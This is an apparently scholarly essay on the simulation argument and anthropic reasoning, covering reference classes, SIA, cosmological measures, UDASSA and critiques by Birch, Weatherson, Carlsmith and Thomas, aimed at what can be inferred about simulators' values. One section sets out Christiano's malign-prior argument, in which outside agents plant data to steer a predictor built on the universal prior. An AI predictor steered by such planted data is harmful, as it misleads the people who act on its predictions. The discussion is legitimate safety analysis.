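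Friederich, in *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017), proposes a less subjective rule, under which the reference class includes exactly those observers we could be, given our background information. This includes simulated people like us and excludes anyone who plainly isn't us. But we must still decide which facts to treat as background and which as evidence. If we treat the harshness of our world as background, the class contains only people in harsh worlds, and we can't infer anything about the simulator from that harshness.

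### Typicality as an assumption

All of these proposals treat us as a random draw from some class. Hartle and Srednicki (2007) argue in *Are We Typical?* that we have no reason to do this. They compare a theory on which intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and far outnumber humans with one on which there are no such beings. If we were a random draw from all the intelligent beings in the solar system, we would almost certainly be Jovians on the first theory, so the fact that we are human would strongly favor the second. Yet it seems absurd to conclude that Jupiter has no intelligent life without looking at it.

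Hartle and Srednicki argue that it is a mistake to multiply the probability of the data by the human share of all intelligent beings. That would be correct if somebody had picked one intelligent being at random and found a human, but nobody did. They point out that they are both human, and that it would be plainly wrong to apply the factor once for each of them. We know how many humans there are, and a theory's predictions about intelligent beings on Jupiter don't affect how well it predicts that number.

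The example also applies to simulators. Suppose one simulator cares only about humanlike minds and creates our world alone, while another values minds of every sort and creates our world and 99 equally populous worlds of strange minds. If the two simulators start out equally probable, SSA with the widest reference class gives the second a probability of about 1%. But our not being strange would be an odd reason to conclude that our simulators dislike strange minds.

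In *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007), Garriga and Vilenkin reply that one can keep typicality and avoid the absurd result by adding SIA, which cancels the penalty on the theory with Jovians just as it cancels the doomsday argument. They admit that SIA is controversial. In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), Carroll prefers Neal's method, in which we already know from our data that we are not Jovians.

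A more serious objection is that Hartle and Srednicki's approach makes it hard to learn anything in a universe so large that somebody makes every possible observation. They take our data to be that *at least one* observing system sees what we see, and exact copies of us elsewhere add nothing. The re-enactor therefore stays at 1/2, as with the minimal class. According to *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007), the approach would end experimental science, and building a second laboratory would make the results from both less conclusive. Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, would require a theory's probabilities for all possible observations to add up to one. "Somebody sees red" and "somebody sees blue" can both be certain, so they don't meet this requirement.

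Hartle and Srednicki let people assume typicality but want them to include it openly in their prior probabilities, where others can criticise it and later data can correct it. Part of the assumption can already be checked. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) suggests that readers test whether they are typical humans by comparing facts about themselves with the world's population, but it has to use a thought experiment to extend typicality to observers on other worlds. We can't make that comparison for simulators, so a 0.999 that depends on our being typical of them, or of their descendants, is largely an assumption about them.

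### Whether SIA escapes

Neal shows with a short calculation that SIA avoids much of this trouble. Suppose a world has C observers in the reference class, of whom D have our evidence. SIA multiplies the world's probability by C, and treating ourselves as a random draw from the class multiplies it by D/C. The combined factor is D for any reference class that includes everyone with our evidence.

To count D, we still have to decide what makes one observer. Suppose the re-enactor is cautious and runs every simulation on two machines in case one fails. If each machine holds separate people, world A has 2,001 populations with our evidence. If the backups are the same people stored twice, it has 1,001. On the first count, SIA doubles the odds of cautious simulators relative to careless ones. The speed of the machines could matter too. Bostrom finds it plausible to count observers by how much experience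 they have, so that a faster computer produces more of them per second.

It is also unclear when two people have the same evidence. Tomasik imagines two men whose experiences are identical, except that one has a yellow duck in the corner of his eye, which his visual system processes but which never reaches his higher thoughts. Tomasik is inclined to treat the men as indistinguishable. He would even allow that two agents may count as indistinguishable when their data differ but they lack the time to work out the difference.

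Suppose one simulator runs 1,000 flawless re-enactments, and a less careful one runs 1,000 of which 900 contain glitches that the inhabitants could detect but never notice. If unnoticed glitches make no difference to one's evidence, SIA treats the two simulators alike. If they do, and our own world has none, SIA favours the careful simulator by about ten to one.

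## Infinite ensembles and the choice of a measure

The calculations so far have used finite numbers of civilisations and simulations. But if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks it may well be, it probably contains infinitely many civilisations of every kind that can exist. The share of them that is benevolent is then infinity divided by infinity, which has no definite value.

Suppose there are infinitely many benevolent civilisations, B1, B2, B3, ..., and infinitely many indifferent ones, I1, I2, I3, .... If we list them alternately, as B1, I1, B2, I2, ..., the benevolent share of the list tends to 1/2. If we instead put two indifferent civilisations after each benevolent one, as B1, I1, I2, B2, I3, I4, ..., the share tends to 1/3. Both lists contain every civilisation exactly once and differ only in order. Other orders give 1% or 99%. *Eternal inflation and its implications*, by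 the physicist Guth, makes the same point with whole numbers. If they are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, ..., two thirds of them appear to be odd.

Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, give up the requirement that beliefs not depend on how the civilisations are listed. Under that requirement, someone who could belong to any of these civilisations would need a credence of 1/2 in belonging to a benevolent one, because one can sort the civilisations into pairs with one benevolent member each. That person would also need a credence of 1/3, because one can sort the same civilisations into groups of three with one benevolent member each. Nobody can have both credences, so the only consistent way to meet the requirement would be to feel certain that the number of observers is finite, which Dorr and Arntzenius think is unreasonable.

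### What a measure adds

A measure avoids the problem by giving the civilisations relative weights. Guth and Vanchurin (2011) point out in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* that without a measure, a theory of an infinite universe could only distinguish possible events from impossible ones.

In ordinary space there is often an obvious measure. Dorr and Arntzenius imagine an infinite plain covered with black and white houses in a chessboard pattern, each with one inhabitant who has never seen the outside. An inhabitant should surely be 50% confident that their house is black. We could list the houses in an order that gives 1/3 instead, but we would have to jump back and forth over ever greater distances. Dorr and Arntzenius think we can prefer a simpler method, as we prefer simpler theories elsewhere. The simpler method is to draw a sphere, find what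 share of their time the observers inside it spend in black houses, and take the limit as the sphere grows.

This works as long as every finite region contains finitely many observers with finite lives, the share tends to the same number wherever we centre the spheres, and observers don't travel unlimited distances. Gunter (2019) explains in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* why the centre usually makes no difference. If there is a limit on how densely observers can live, two very large spheres with different centres overlap almost completely, so the observers who are in only one of them barely affect the share.

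The share may still not converge. Adapting one of Gunter's examples, suppose benevolent and indifferent civilisations occupy alternate rings around a central point, and each ring has as much area as everything inside it. As a circle centred on that point grows, the benevolent share within it keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3. Gunter thinks our universe is very unlikely to have this kind of large-scale structure.

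Two simple measures can also disagree. In another of Dorr and Arntzenius's cases, a wall crosses an infinite road. Houses are 100 metres apart to the west of it and 10 kilometres apart to the east. If we count inhabitants within growing spheres, the fraction living in the west is 100/101, but if we count outwards from the wall by the same number of houses in each direction, it is 1/2. Dorr and Arntzenius recommend a weighted average of the simple measures, with more weight on simpler ones. If these two get equal weight, an inhabitant should be about 75% confident of living in the west. If the western civilisations are benevolent and the eastern ones indifferent, the inhabitant should be equally confident of belonging to a benevolent one.

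Their last example is closer to modern cosmology. An infinite plain ends at a cliff, and the houses become smaller and more crowded towards the edge. Black houses are twice as dense in each row as in the row before. Halfway between each black house and the cliff stands a grey house, and halfway between each grey house and the cliff stands a white one. Black houses make up 1/3 of the houses on any straight line to the cliff, since each black house comes with one grey and one white. But they make up 4/7 of any row parallel to the cliff, because the black houses in a row belong to newer families than the grey and white ones, and newer families always outnumber older ones.

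### Eternal inflation and its clocks

Civilisations can be crowded in time in the same way. According to the theory of inflation, the early universe expanded exponentially because space was in an unstable high-energy state called a false vacuum. In a simple diagram by Guth, a region of false vacuum triples in size at each time step, and a third of it decays into a "pocket universe" like the one we see. This leaves two regions of false vacuum as large as the original, then four, then eight, and the process never ends. Guth thinks nearly all models of inflation are eternal in this way, and so produce infinitely many pocket universes.

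We might try to list the pocket universes in the order in which they formed. But no pocket universe forms in the future of another, and relativity then allows different observers to disagree about which came first. We need to choose a clock. Guth and Vanchurin describe the usual procedure:

1. Start with a finite patch of inflating space.
2. Follow freely falling paths from it into the future until a clock on each path reaches a chosen cutoff time.
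3. Count the events of two kinds, say the births of benevolent and indifferent civilisations, in the region that the paths have crossed.
4. Take the ratio of the two counts, and see what it tends to as the cutoff moves ever later.

The result shouldn't depend on the starting patch, but it can depend heavily on the clock. The obvious choice is proper time, which is what an ordinary clock would show if it travelled along the path. With this choice, almost all pocket universes have only just formed wherever we place the cutoff, because the false vacuum grows so fast. According to Guth, the number of pocket universes increases each second by a factor of about exp(10³⁷), or e to the power 10³⁷.

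Guth points out an absurd consequence of this. Suppose a civilisation as advanced as ours needs a certain minimum time to develop. Pocket universes old enough to contain one outnumber those that are a second older by the same enormous factor. We should therefore be practically certain that no civilisation in the visible universe is even one second ahead of us. He says this might explain why nobody has detected alien signals, but he finds it more plausible that the measure is wrong.

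Observation supports him. The universe was hotter when it was younger, and Tegmark calculated that under this measure the chance of seeing background radiation colder than 3 kelvin would be one in 10 to the power of 10⁵⁶, yet the measured temperature is 2.7 kelvin. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* says that a measure, like any other scientific theory, should be simple, general, well defined and consistent with observation, and it rejects this one. It also tries several modifications, none of which fits the data.

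A popular alternative, the scale-factor cutoff, uses a clock that measures expansion instead of seconds. According to *Inflationary paradigm after Planck 2013* (2013), the clock's reading in a simple expanding universe is the logarithm of how far space has stretched. Regions that inflate quickly reach the cutoff after fewer seconds, so they lose most of their advantage. Guth and Vanchurin find that some bias towards youth remains, but that it operates over periods comparable to the age of our universe and would be undetectable. A third option, the causal diamond measure, follows a single path through spacetime and counts only events that could receive a signal from the path's early points and send one to its late points.

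### Young civilisations and hasty simulators

A toy model in *Inflationary Models and Connections to Particle Physics* can show how the choice of measure affects conclusions about values. In the model, 2ⁿ pocket universes form at each step n, and all of them last equally long and have a constant population. Suppose also that each lasts 20 steps and that its civilisations can run simulations only during the last ten. If we stop every history at the cutoff, pocket universes of each age are half as common as those one step younger, and civilisations able to run simulations make up only 1/1,025 of the total. If we instead count the whole history of every pocket universe that formed before the cutoff, civilisations able to run simulations make up half.

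If 90% of young civilisations are warlike but only 10% of old ones are, the typical civilisation is about 90% likely to be warlike on the first count and 50% likely on the second. Both counts eventually include the same civilisations, because moving the cutoff later brings in the whole history of each pocket universe.

Simulators' patience matters too. Guth and Vanchurin describe a related effect in which an experimenter flips a fair coin to decide which of two people sleeps for a minute and which for an hour. More of these experiments begin as the universe grows, so at any cutoff there have been more awakenings from short naps than from long ones. If the universe expands by a factor of Z during the 59 minutes between the two awakenings, someone who wakes up should assign a probability of Z/(Z + 1) to having taken the short nap.

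We can replace the sleepers with two equally common kinds of civilisation that run equally many simulations, one as soon as it can and the other ten steps later. In the toy model, stopping at the cutoff gives the hasty simulators 1,024 times as much weight as the patient ones. Delay also reduces the simulations' share of the total weight. A million simulations that begin 20 steps after the original history have slightly less weight together than that history alone. With the proper-time cutoff, even a one-second delay would outweigh any plausible number of simulations, so we should be almost certain that we live in base reality. With the scale-factor cutoff, a delay of a million years would change the odds by only a small fraction of one per cent.

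So the evidence that we are probably simulated, and any evidence that simulators are hasty, can both depend on which clock we use. Cosmologists have not agreed on one. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) reports that most approaches lead to similar conclusions, although the problem is not fully solved, but *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) finds that the approaches' predictions vary widely. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, also describes the problem as unsolved.

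*Classical and Stochastic Trans-Planckian Censorship* (2026) gives an example of the disagreement. It examines what fraction of an eternally inflating universe violates a conjectured limit on how long inflation can last. For the same physical model, the scale-factor cutoff gives a fraction that tends to one, while another method, which keeps only histories in which inflation ends, makes violations very rare.

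### How far evidence can choose the measure

Dorr and Arntzenius don't think the measure problem is a reason to reject eternal inflation, though some physicists do. Bad measures do little harm in their weighted average. Suppose two simple measures start with equal weight, and the first makes our observations a million times less likely than the second does. Once we take those observations into account, the first has almost no influence on our beliefs. They think cosmologists already do much the same thing. When a measure implies that most observers are nothing like us, cosmologists look for another simple measure that fits the same theory of the universe.

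This is reassuring for predictions about the background radiation, but less so for predictions about values. Our observations can rule out measures on which almost nobody sees what we see. But two measures that make our observations equally likely may still imply different shares of benevolent civilisations among those a billion years older than ours. If one share is 1/3 and the other is 4/7, and we began with equal confidence in both measures, our estimate stays at about 45%. That estimate depends on how we weighted the two measures at the start, and learning more about our own surroundings need not change it.

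It is also unclear whether a true share exists. Tegmark has written that nature has a correct measure and that we need to find out which one it is. Dorr and Arntzenius see no good reason to believe in such a fact beyond the ordinary physical facts about fields and spacetime. On their view, a measure describes how a reasonable person divides their confidence. "Most civilisations are benevolent" would then not describe an infinite universe in the way that "most people in this room are tall" describes a room.

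Other philosophers doubt that it is more rational to divide confidence evenly. *Against Self-Location* (2024) appeals to Bertrand's paradox, in which one question about a randomly chosen line across a circle has several answers, depending on what "randomly" means. It concludes that treating all of one's possible locations alike is not a basic principle of rationality, which may undermine some reasoning about multiverses and simulations. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) consider letting people favour some locations over others. Allowing this would help address the worry that we are Boltzmann brains, observers that form by chance and have false memories, but they find that it leads to puzzles about how to respond to known chances. The same freedom would also let someone favour locations with kind simulators, unless a further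 rule forbade it.

### SIA with infinite populations

Infinity causes another problem for SIA. Like Adelstein, Gunter concludes that if we start with any nonzero credence in an infinite population, SIA makes us certain of it. That leaves only infinite worlds to compare, and they all have infinitely many observers like us, so SIA no longer favours a world of keen re-enactors over a world of abstainers.

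The same thing can happen when every possible world is finite. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that our simulators run two re-enactments, a 1/4 chance that they run four, a 1/8 chance that they run eight, and so on without limit. The expected number is infinite. Under SIA, we multiply each probability by the number of re-enactments and get one every time, and an endless series of ones cannot be scaled to add up to 100%. Someone with these starting probabilities therefore cannot use SIA to say how likely the simulators are to be modest or obsessive.

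Gunter suggests replacing the number of observers with their density. Suppose civilisations are equally common in two infinite universes, but each re-enacts its history 1,000 times in the first and never in the second. People like us are then 1,001 times as dense in the first, and the probability of the re-enactors' universe rises from 1/2 to 0.999, as in the finite case. But if the re-enactors also prefer open space and spread out 1,001 times more thinly, the two effects cancel and the probability stays at 1/2.

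Density also requires a common unit of volume. Gunter imagines two universes that are identical except that everything in one, down to the electrons, is 50% smaller. It would be strange to favour the smaller one because it has more observers per cubic metre, so he proposes measuring volume by the amount of information a region can hold.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, defend what amounts to SIA, applied to observers who believe exactly what we believe about ourselves and our surroundings. One of their arguments is that reasoning as if one were randomly drawn from those observers maximises the expected fraction of observers who make correct predictions. They set the measure problem aside and expect their method to apply to infinite universes once someone has solved it. In an infinite universe, their argument also needs a measure to define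 the fraction of observers.

Dorr and Arntzenius reject SIA's preference for large populations even in finite universes. They object, much as in the presumptuous philosopher case, that it would make us confident, before any astronomical observation, that the average galaxy contains many inhabited solar systems.

### Quantum branches

Quantum mechanics raises a similar issue but supplies its own weights. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in a separate branch of reality, and the theory gives each branch a weight. Bostrom uses a fair quantum coin flip to show how this could affect the simulation argument for someone who rejects SIA.

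Suppose the flip decides whether a civilisation becomes the re-enactor, which runs 1,000 simulations, or the abstainer. If only one outcome happens, the chance of being simulated is about 0.50, as it was under SSA with the narrowest reference class. If both branches are real and have equal weight, the simulated populations have a total weight of 500 and the two unsimulated ones have a total weight of 1. The chance of being simulated is then 500/501, or about 0.998.

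SIA gives 0.998 in either case, because it already counts people across possible worlds just as one would count them across real branches on the many-worlds interpretation. Bostrom adds that the expected number of simulated people, weighted by branch, is no greater on that interpretation. In this example it is 500 either way. Someone who cares impartially about everyone's welfare may therefore have no reason to act differently.

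The interpretation can also change beliefs about simulators' values. Suppose the flip turns the civilisation into historians, who run 1,000 simulations, or entertainers, who run ten. If only one outcome happens and we reject SIA, a simulated person should be only about 52% confident that historians are responsible, because nearly everyone is simulated whichever way the coin lands. If both branches are real, that rises to 99%, even though the historians and entertainers are the same in both cases.

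Branch weights matter as much as the number of simulations. If the branch with the 1,000 simulations had a weight of one in a million, the chance of being simulated would be about 0.1%, even if both branches were real. Quantum theory can give the branch weights for a known event, but nobody knows the physical chance that a civilisation like ours comes to enjoy re-enacting its past.

### Weighting by simplicity

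A more ambitious approach applies one measure to every world that a computer could generate. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal prior, which assigns probabilities to sequences of data according to how easily a computer program can produce them. Imagine feeding random coin flips into a general-purpose computer as its program. The prior probability of a sequence is the chance that the output begins with it:

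prior of a sequence = sum of 2^(−length) over all programs whose output begins with that sequence

Length is in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's contribution. The prior therefore favours data with short explanations.

UDASSA, which stands for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", applies the same idea to observers. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested it on a mailing list in the late 1990s, though he has since rejected it. An observer's weight depends on the programs that output a description of that observer's experience. Such a program typically has one part that generates a world and another that finds the observer in it, so that roughly:

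weight of an observer ≈ 2^−(bits to specify the world + bits to find the observer in it)

This weighting works well for infinite ensembles, because the weights of infinitely many observers still have a finite total. But it makes an observer's weight depend on their location. If specifying where one civilisation is takes ten more bits than specifying where another is in the same world, the first gets about a thousandth of the second's weight.

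UDASSA also gives a different answer about the re-enactor. Suppose that finding the building with all 1,000 simulations takes as many bits as finding the original population, and that picking out one simulation inside it takes about ten more. Each simulation then has 1/1,024 of the original's weight, and all of them together have slightly less weight than the original. The re-enactor's world has only about twice the weight of the abstainer's, so its probability rises from 1/2 to about 0.66, where SIA would give 0.999. UDASSA favours simulators whose simulations are easier to locate, so if the building takes ten fewer bits to find, the probability is again about 0.999.

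The universal prior has two well-known problems. No computer can calculate it exactly, and program lengths depend on the choice of computer. Switching computers changes the lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which matters little after enough data, but a 20-bit change can shift the odds between two kinds of simulator by a factor of about a million. Tomasik tries two ways of combining Solomonoff's prior with anthropic reasoning, but worries that one leads to solipsism and finds that the other also has strange consequences.

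### Agents who try to sway the prior

In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that other agents might deliberately exploit the universal prior. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a situation in which this could matter. People build a predictor that uses the prior, feed it data from a sensor and ask it to predict the next data. They plan to act on the prediction. The next data will come from someone who will spend a year thinking in a sealed room.

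The predictor considers every program that fits the data so far, including programs that generate entire universes. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) cites Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules, as evidence that very short programs can produce rich worlds. Agents with goals could evolve in some of these worlds. They might work out that people elsewhere use the universal prior, and choose a spot in their own universe that a short program could find. There they would write the sensor's data, followed by a continuation chosen to make those people act as the agents wish.

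The program "generate this universe and read what is written at this spot" has then predicted every reading correctly. It competes with a program that generates our universe and finds the sensor. If the agents' program is ten bits shorter, the predictor gives it about a thousand times as much weight. It might well be shorter, because the agents can choose a spot that is easy to find, whereas nobody chose the sensor's place in our universe for that reason. The agents can also concentrate on data that people will use for important decisions. Which program gets more weight depends on their lengths, which nobody has worked out.

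The argument gives some information about the agents' values. Agents who are content with their own universe write nothing, so the messages come only from those who want to affect events outside it. If 99% of a simple world's inhabitants would leave us alone, the other 1% would still write all the messages. But we can't infer from the argument what these agents want to happen. Some might want to rescue us and others to exploit us, and both would have a reason to write. Groups with opposite aims could also promote different continuations, including the honest one, and it is unclear which would prevail.

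Cole Wyeth describes one reply in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). If the universal prior is a good guide to what we should believe, and it gives a high probability to being in a simulation whose owners will interfere, then we should take that possibility seriously. The predictor would have made no mistake, and nobody would have attacked it. Wyeth used to find this persuasive but has partly changed his mind. If the reply is correct, Christiano's argument becomes an ordinary simulation argument with simplicity as its measure, and it supports giving more weight to simulators who want to influence decisions.

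A commenter on Wyeth's post suggests that the problem concerns decisions more than beliefs. The agents gain only if their messages change what people do, so someone who reliably refuses to act as the agents want would remove their reason for writing. The agents also need somebody to be using the prior, or something close to it, and an approximation that is practical to compute might be unable to generate whole universes with inhabitants. Both replies make interference less likely without showing that the agents are any kinder.

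### What survives a change of measure

Some claims about values need no measure. If agents with certain values are possible, and an infinite universe produces everything possible, then such agents exist. Claims that hold without exception don't need a measure either. If civilisations had to become cooperative before they could survive long enough to run simulations, 100% of simulators would be cooperative under any listing, clock or simplicity weighting.

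In an infinite universe, a claim about nearly all civilisations has no definite meaning until someone chooses a measure. Even if only one mature civilisation in a billion is cruel, there are infinitely many cruel ones, and the civilisations can be listed in an order that puts the cruel ones in the majority. The same problem affects the simulation argument, because two of its three possibilities are that almost no civilisations reach maturity and that almost no mature civilisations run ancestor-simulations.

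A claim about the share of civilisations with particular values is safer when that share is similar everywhere. Suppose that between 60% and 80% of civilisations are benevolent in every cluster of galaxies, at every stage of its history. Any measure that weights whole clusters, stage by stage, must then give a benevolent share between 60% and 80%, because an average cannot fall outside the range of the figures averaged. The proper-time and scale-factor cutoffs could not move the share outside that range, however heavily they favoured young clusters. UDASSA still could, because it weights civilisations individually and might give indifferent ones more weight for being easier to locate.

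Conclusions are most fragile when a value correlates with age, delay, spacing or conspicuousness, because the measures weight these differently. Patience and a wish for privacy are clear examples. Kindness might be another if civilisations need a long time to become kind, but we would need to know how values change as civilisations age to say which measures make kindness common.

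## Whether evidence from inside a simulation reaches outside it

We can study the values of only one civilisation over time, our own. Everything we know about computers, history and minds also comes from our world. If somebody is simulating that world, they chose what it contains. Its physics, its past and its people may all differ from those of base reality, the level that is not simulated.

This undermines the inference that our simulators, if we have any, are something like our descendants. We expect our descendants to have powerful computers and an interest in their past, so we imagine the simulators as a later generation of a humanlike civilisation studying its own history. But our descendants will live in the simulated world rather than the simulators' world. The inference works only if the simulators' past resembled our present, and our evidence for that comes from a world they made.

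Suppose our simulators are either copyists, who re-create their own past, or inventors, who make up worlds unlike any they have known. Suppose the two seem equally likely and make the same number of people, and that people in copied worlds are always curious about their history, as we are. If people in half of the invented worlds are also curious about theirs, our own curiosity raises our credence that our simulators are copyists from 1/2 to 2/3. If people in all of the invented worlds are curious, it stays at 1/2. To choose between these figures, we would have to know what inventors like to put in their worlds, and we can't learn that by observing our own.

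### Birch's three claims

The simulation argument itself may rely on evidence that a simulated person would not have. Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Good evidence: science supports claims about the physical limits of computation.
2. Impoverished evidence: my evidence supports no claim that bears on whether I am simulated, such as the claim that I have two real human hands.
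3. Parity of evidence: I know at least as much about my own body as I do about the limits of computation.

Bostrom needs the first claim to show that a mature civilisation could run vast numbers of simulations. He needs the second to infer his own chance of being simulated from the share of people who are. He compares this inference to learning that 60% of people carry a piece of DNA with no visible effects. Someone who knows nothing else should be 60% confident of carrying it, but if the DNA turned people's hair red, they could check their hair colour instead of relying on the percentage.

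The simplest solution is to give up the second claim. Someone who knows they have real hands can accept that one of Bostrom's three possibilities is true and still be sure they are not simulated.

Bostrom could instead give up the first claim and argue that either we are simulated or our evidence about computers is sound and the original argument applies. Birch thinks this fails and changes the DNA example to show why. Suppose that only people without the DNA can rely on the figure they hear. Someone who hears "60%" has no clear reason to be at least 60% confident of carrying the DNA, because if they do carry it, the true figure could be anything.

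One could reject the third claim by arguing that a simulated computer needs a real one at least as powerful to run it, so even simulated people can work out a minimum power for the computers outside. Birch replies that simulators could give one observer the impression of powerful computers without building any. He imagines civilisations that enjoy giving simulated people much more permissive laws of physics than the real ones. A simulated person could be confident only that the real limits allow at least one civilisation to run at least one simulation.

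Birch gives more weight to a defence based on work by the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose a human and a brain in a vat live in the same universe and have exactly the same experiences, and the human's beliefs about that universe are well founded. If I don't know which of them I am, I can still trust those beliefs, because they concern the same universe either way. But if I know that bananas look a different colour to the brain in the vat, I can no longer trust my beliefs about the colour of bananas. Birch accepts that exact duplicates could rescue Bostrom's argument in this way, but he thinks simulations are very unlikely to produce them, and he sees no reason to expect inexact duplicates to be accurate about physics.

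Simulators could misrepresent values as easily as they could misrepresent the colour of bananas. If they copied their ancestors' world perfectly, we would have the same evidence about human nature that those ancestors had, and we could use it to predict what their descendants would want. If they made their ancestors look kinder than they really were, our evidence about kindness would be unreliable even if our physics were correct. On Birch's view, then, we could infer something about simulators who copy their ancestors only if we already knew that they copied faithfully, and we could infer almost nothing about simulators in general.

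### Weatherson's objection and Bostrom's reply

The philosopher Brian Weatherson had raised a similar objection in *Are You a Sim?* (2003). It is easiest to see if our evidence consists of what we know. An unsimulated person who looks around knows that they have real, physical eyeballs, and a simulated person can't know this. The two therefore have different evidence, even though everything looks the same to both. The unsimulated person's evidence rules out being simulated, however many simulated people there are.

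Bostrom (2005), in *The simulation argument*, replied to him. According to Birch, Bostrom agrees that the share of simulated people should set our credence only before we consider other evidence. But Bostrom argues, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, that if nearly everyone with experiences like ours is simulated, illusions are everywhere and we should distrust our senses on one narrow matter, how we are physically implemented. Carlsmith finds this plausible. Normally we can be confident that we are not brains in vats, but not if we learn that aliens have been putting most people's brains in vats while they sleep.

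Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers also point out that simulated people may have eyeballs. In a detailed enough simulation, the word "eyeballs" refers to whatever the inhabitants see with, so their belief that they have eyeballs is true.

If Bostrom is right, we can keep most of our beliefs about psychology and history even if we are simulated, but those beliefs may then be true only of simulated people. If "humans" refers to the people in our world, then "humans are curious about their past" can be true even if no simulator is curious about anything. So we can't infer simulators' values from either Weatherson's position or Bostrom's. On Weatherson's view, an unsimulated person has no simulators to wonder about, and Bostrom's reply shows only that we can't dismiss the possibility that we have simulators.

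### Carlsmith's two types of argument

Carlsmith thinks the simulation argument can avoid much of this trouble by assuming less. He distinguishes two types. A Type 1 argument, such as Bostrom's, starts from the premise that certain claims about computing power are very likely, and moves from there to what mature civilisations would do with that power. A Type 2 argument relies only on the claim that we can't give much credence to being unsimulated in a world where almost everyone in a suitable group, such as people who seem to live early in their civilisation's history, is simulated. It makes no assumption about computing power.

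Type 1 arguments face a further problem besides selective scepticism. Suppose someone is 99% confident in Bostrom's figures for computing power, and assigns a third of that 99% to being simulated. Even if they assign the remaining 1% entirely to being simulated by people with different computers, they must still think that, if they are simulated, the figures are about 97% likely to hold in the simulators' world, which is a lot of confidence about a world they have never observed. A Type 1 argument could support an inference about simulators who copy their own past, but largely because anyone making it assumes from the start that our world is a good guide to theirs.

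Type 2 arguments don't need that assumption, and Carlsmith thinks they apply very widely. He imagines that a government announces a plan to run a billion simulations of its own early history, none of which will contain the exact books on your shelf. He doesn't think you can conclude from seeing those books that you are unsimulated, because people in such simulations would hear the same announcement and could draw the same conclusion from their own shelves. He thinks your particular books are no more likely to belong to an unsimulated person than to any one of the simulated people.

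Carlsmith then changes the plan so that the government will simulate only squid people with tentacle arms. You have hands, so you are certainly not one of those squids. But there are similar possible worlds in which, say, lions simulate humans who wrongly believe they will simulate squids. If humans are as likely to be the simulated as the simulators, you should again doubt that you are unsimulated in a world full of simulations. He admits that this is counterintuitive, and it is only his best guess.

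If he is right about the squids, the argument covers more possible simulators, because they no longer have to resemble us, but we are further from knowing what they want. We can't infer from the humans' plans why lions would simulate humans, or whether the lions care about their own history.

A Type 2 argument also doesn't establish that there are any simulators. Suppose someone gives a 20% credence to being in a world with 999,999 simulated people for each unsimulated one. They can give at most one chance in five million to being both in that world and unsimulated. They could give nearly all of the 20% to being simulated, or they could lower the 20%. Carlsmith thinks lowering it just to avoid the conclusion looks dogmatic, but a Type 2 argument doesn't rule that out. The argument alone therefore supports no inference about the values of copyists or of simulators in general.

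### Starting from the assumption that we are not simulated

Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, repairs the argument differently. He drops the claim that most people are simulated, because we could gather good evidence for it only if we were unsimulated ourselves. Instead, he asks what we should expect if we are unsimulated. His argument has three premises:

1. If I am not simulated, the expected number of simulated people for each unsimulated one is high, among people who live on some version of twenty-first-century Earth.
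2. If I knew only that I belonged to this group and what that ratio was, my odds of being simulated should equal the ratio.
3. The rest of my evidence makes little difference to those odds or to the expected ratio.

In Thomas's example, if we are unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that nobody simulates people like us and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is therefore 10. Out of 100 equally likely cases in which we are unsimulated, 90 have no simulations and ten have many. By the second premise, we are 100 times as likely to be simulated as unsimulated in a world with many simulations, so for those ten cases there must be 1,000 equally likely ones in which we are simulated. The odds that we are simulated are at least 1,000 to 100, or ten to one, even though simulations probably never happen if we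 are unsimulated.

Thomas answers much of Birch's charge by using our evidence about computers only on the assumption that we are not simulated. If we are not simulated, that evidence is about base reality.

A version of Weatherson's objection still threatens the third premise. Our universe seems vast and mostly lifeless, and simulators could save much effort by simulating a small inhabited part and faking the rest. If we know the universe really is vast, we have strong evidence that we are unsimulated. Thomas tentatively suggests that we may not know this, because the way things appear to us is strong evidence that we are simulated.

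Thomas doesn't apply his argument to values, but we can add motives to the example. Suppose that in nine of the ten cases with simulations, our descendants are historians who make 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one, and that in the tenth they are entertainers who make 1,000. The first nine add 900 cases in which historians simulate us, and the tenth adds 1,000 in which entertainers do. If nobody else could be simulating us, we should be 50% confident that entertainers simulate us, 45% confident that historians do and 5% confident that nobody does.

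This calculation leaves out inventors. The assumption that we are unsimulated excludes any world without unsimulated people like us, and Thomas's argument places no limit on how likely such a world is. We could add 8,000 cases in which inventors simulate us without contradicting any of his premises. The combined share of historians and entertainers would then fall from 95% to 19%. So the argument lets us infer the relative chances of different simulators who copy their own past, but not of simulators in general. Even that inference depends on a forecast of what our descendants will want.

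### Carlsmith's objection to Thomas

Carlsmith argues that Thomas's first premise fails to account for the lesson of the simulation argument. In one of his cases, simulations seem impossibly expensive, a stable world government has permanently banned them, and an asteroid is about to kill nearly everyone. Expert forecasters, who assume they are not simulated, still estimate a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity will survive and run a billion billion simulations of the present. The expected number of simulations is a billion, so Thomas's argument implies that these people are almost certainly simulated.

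Carlsmith replies that we need not accept the forecast. He argues that the forecasters have not accounted for the lesson of the simulation argument, which is that we can't give much credence to being unsimulated in a world full of simulated people.

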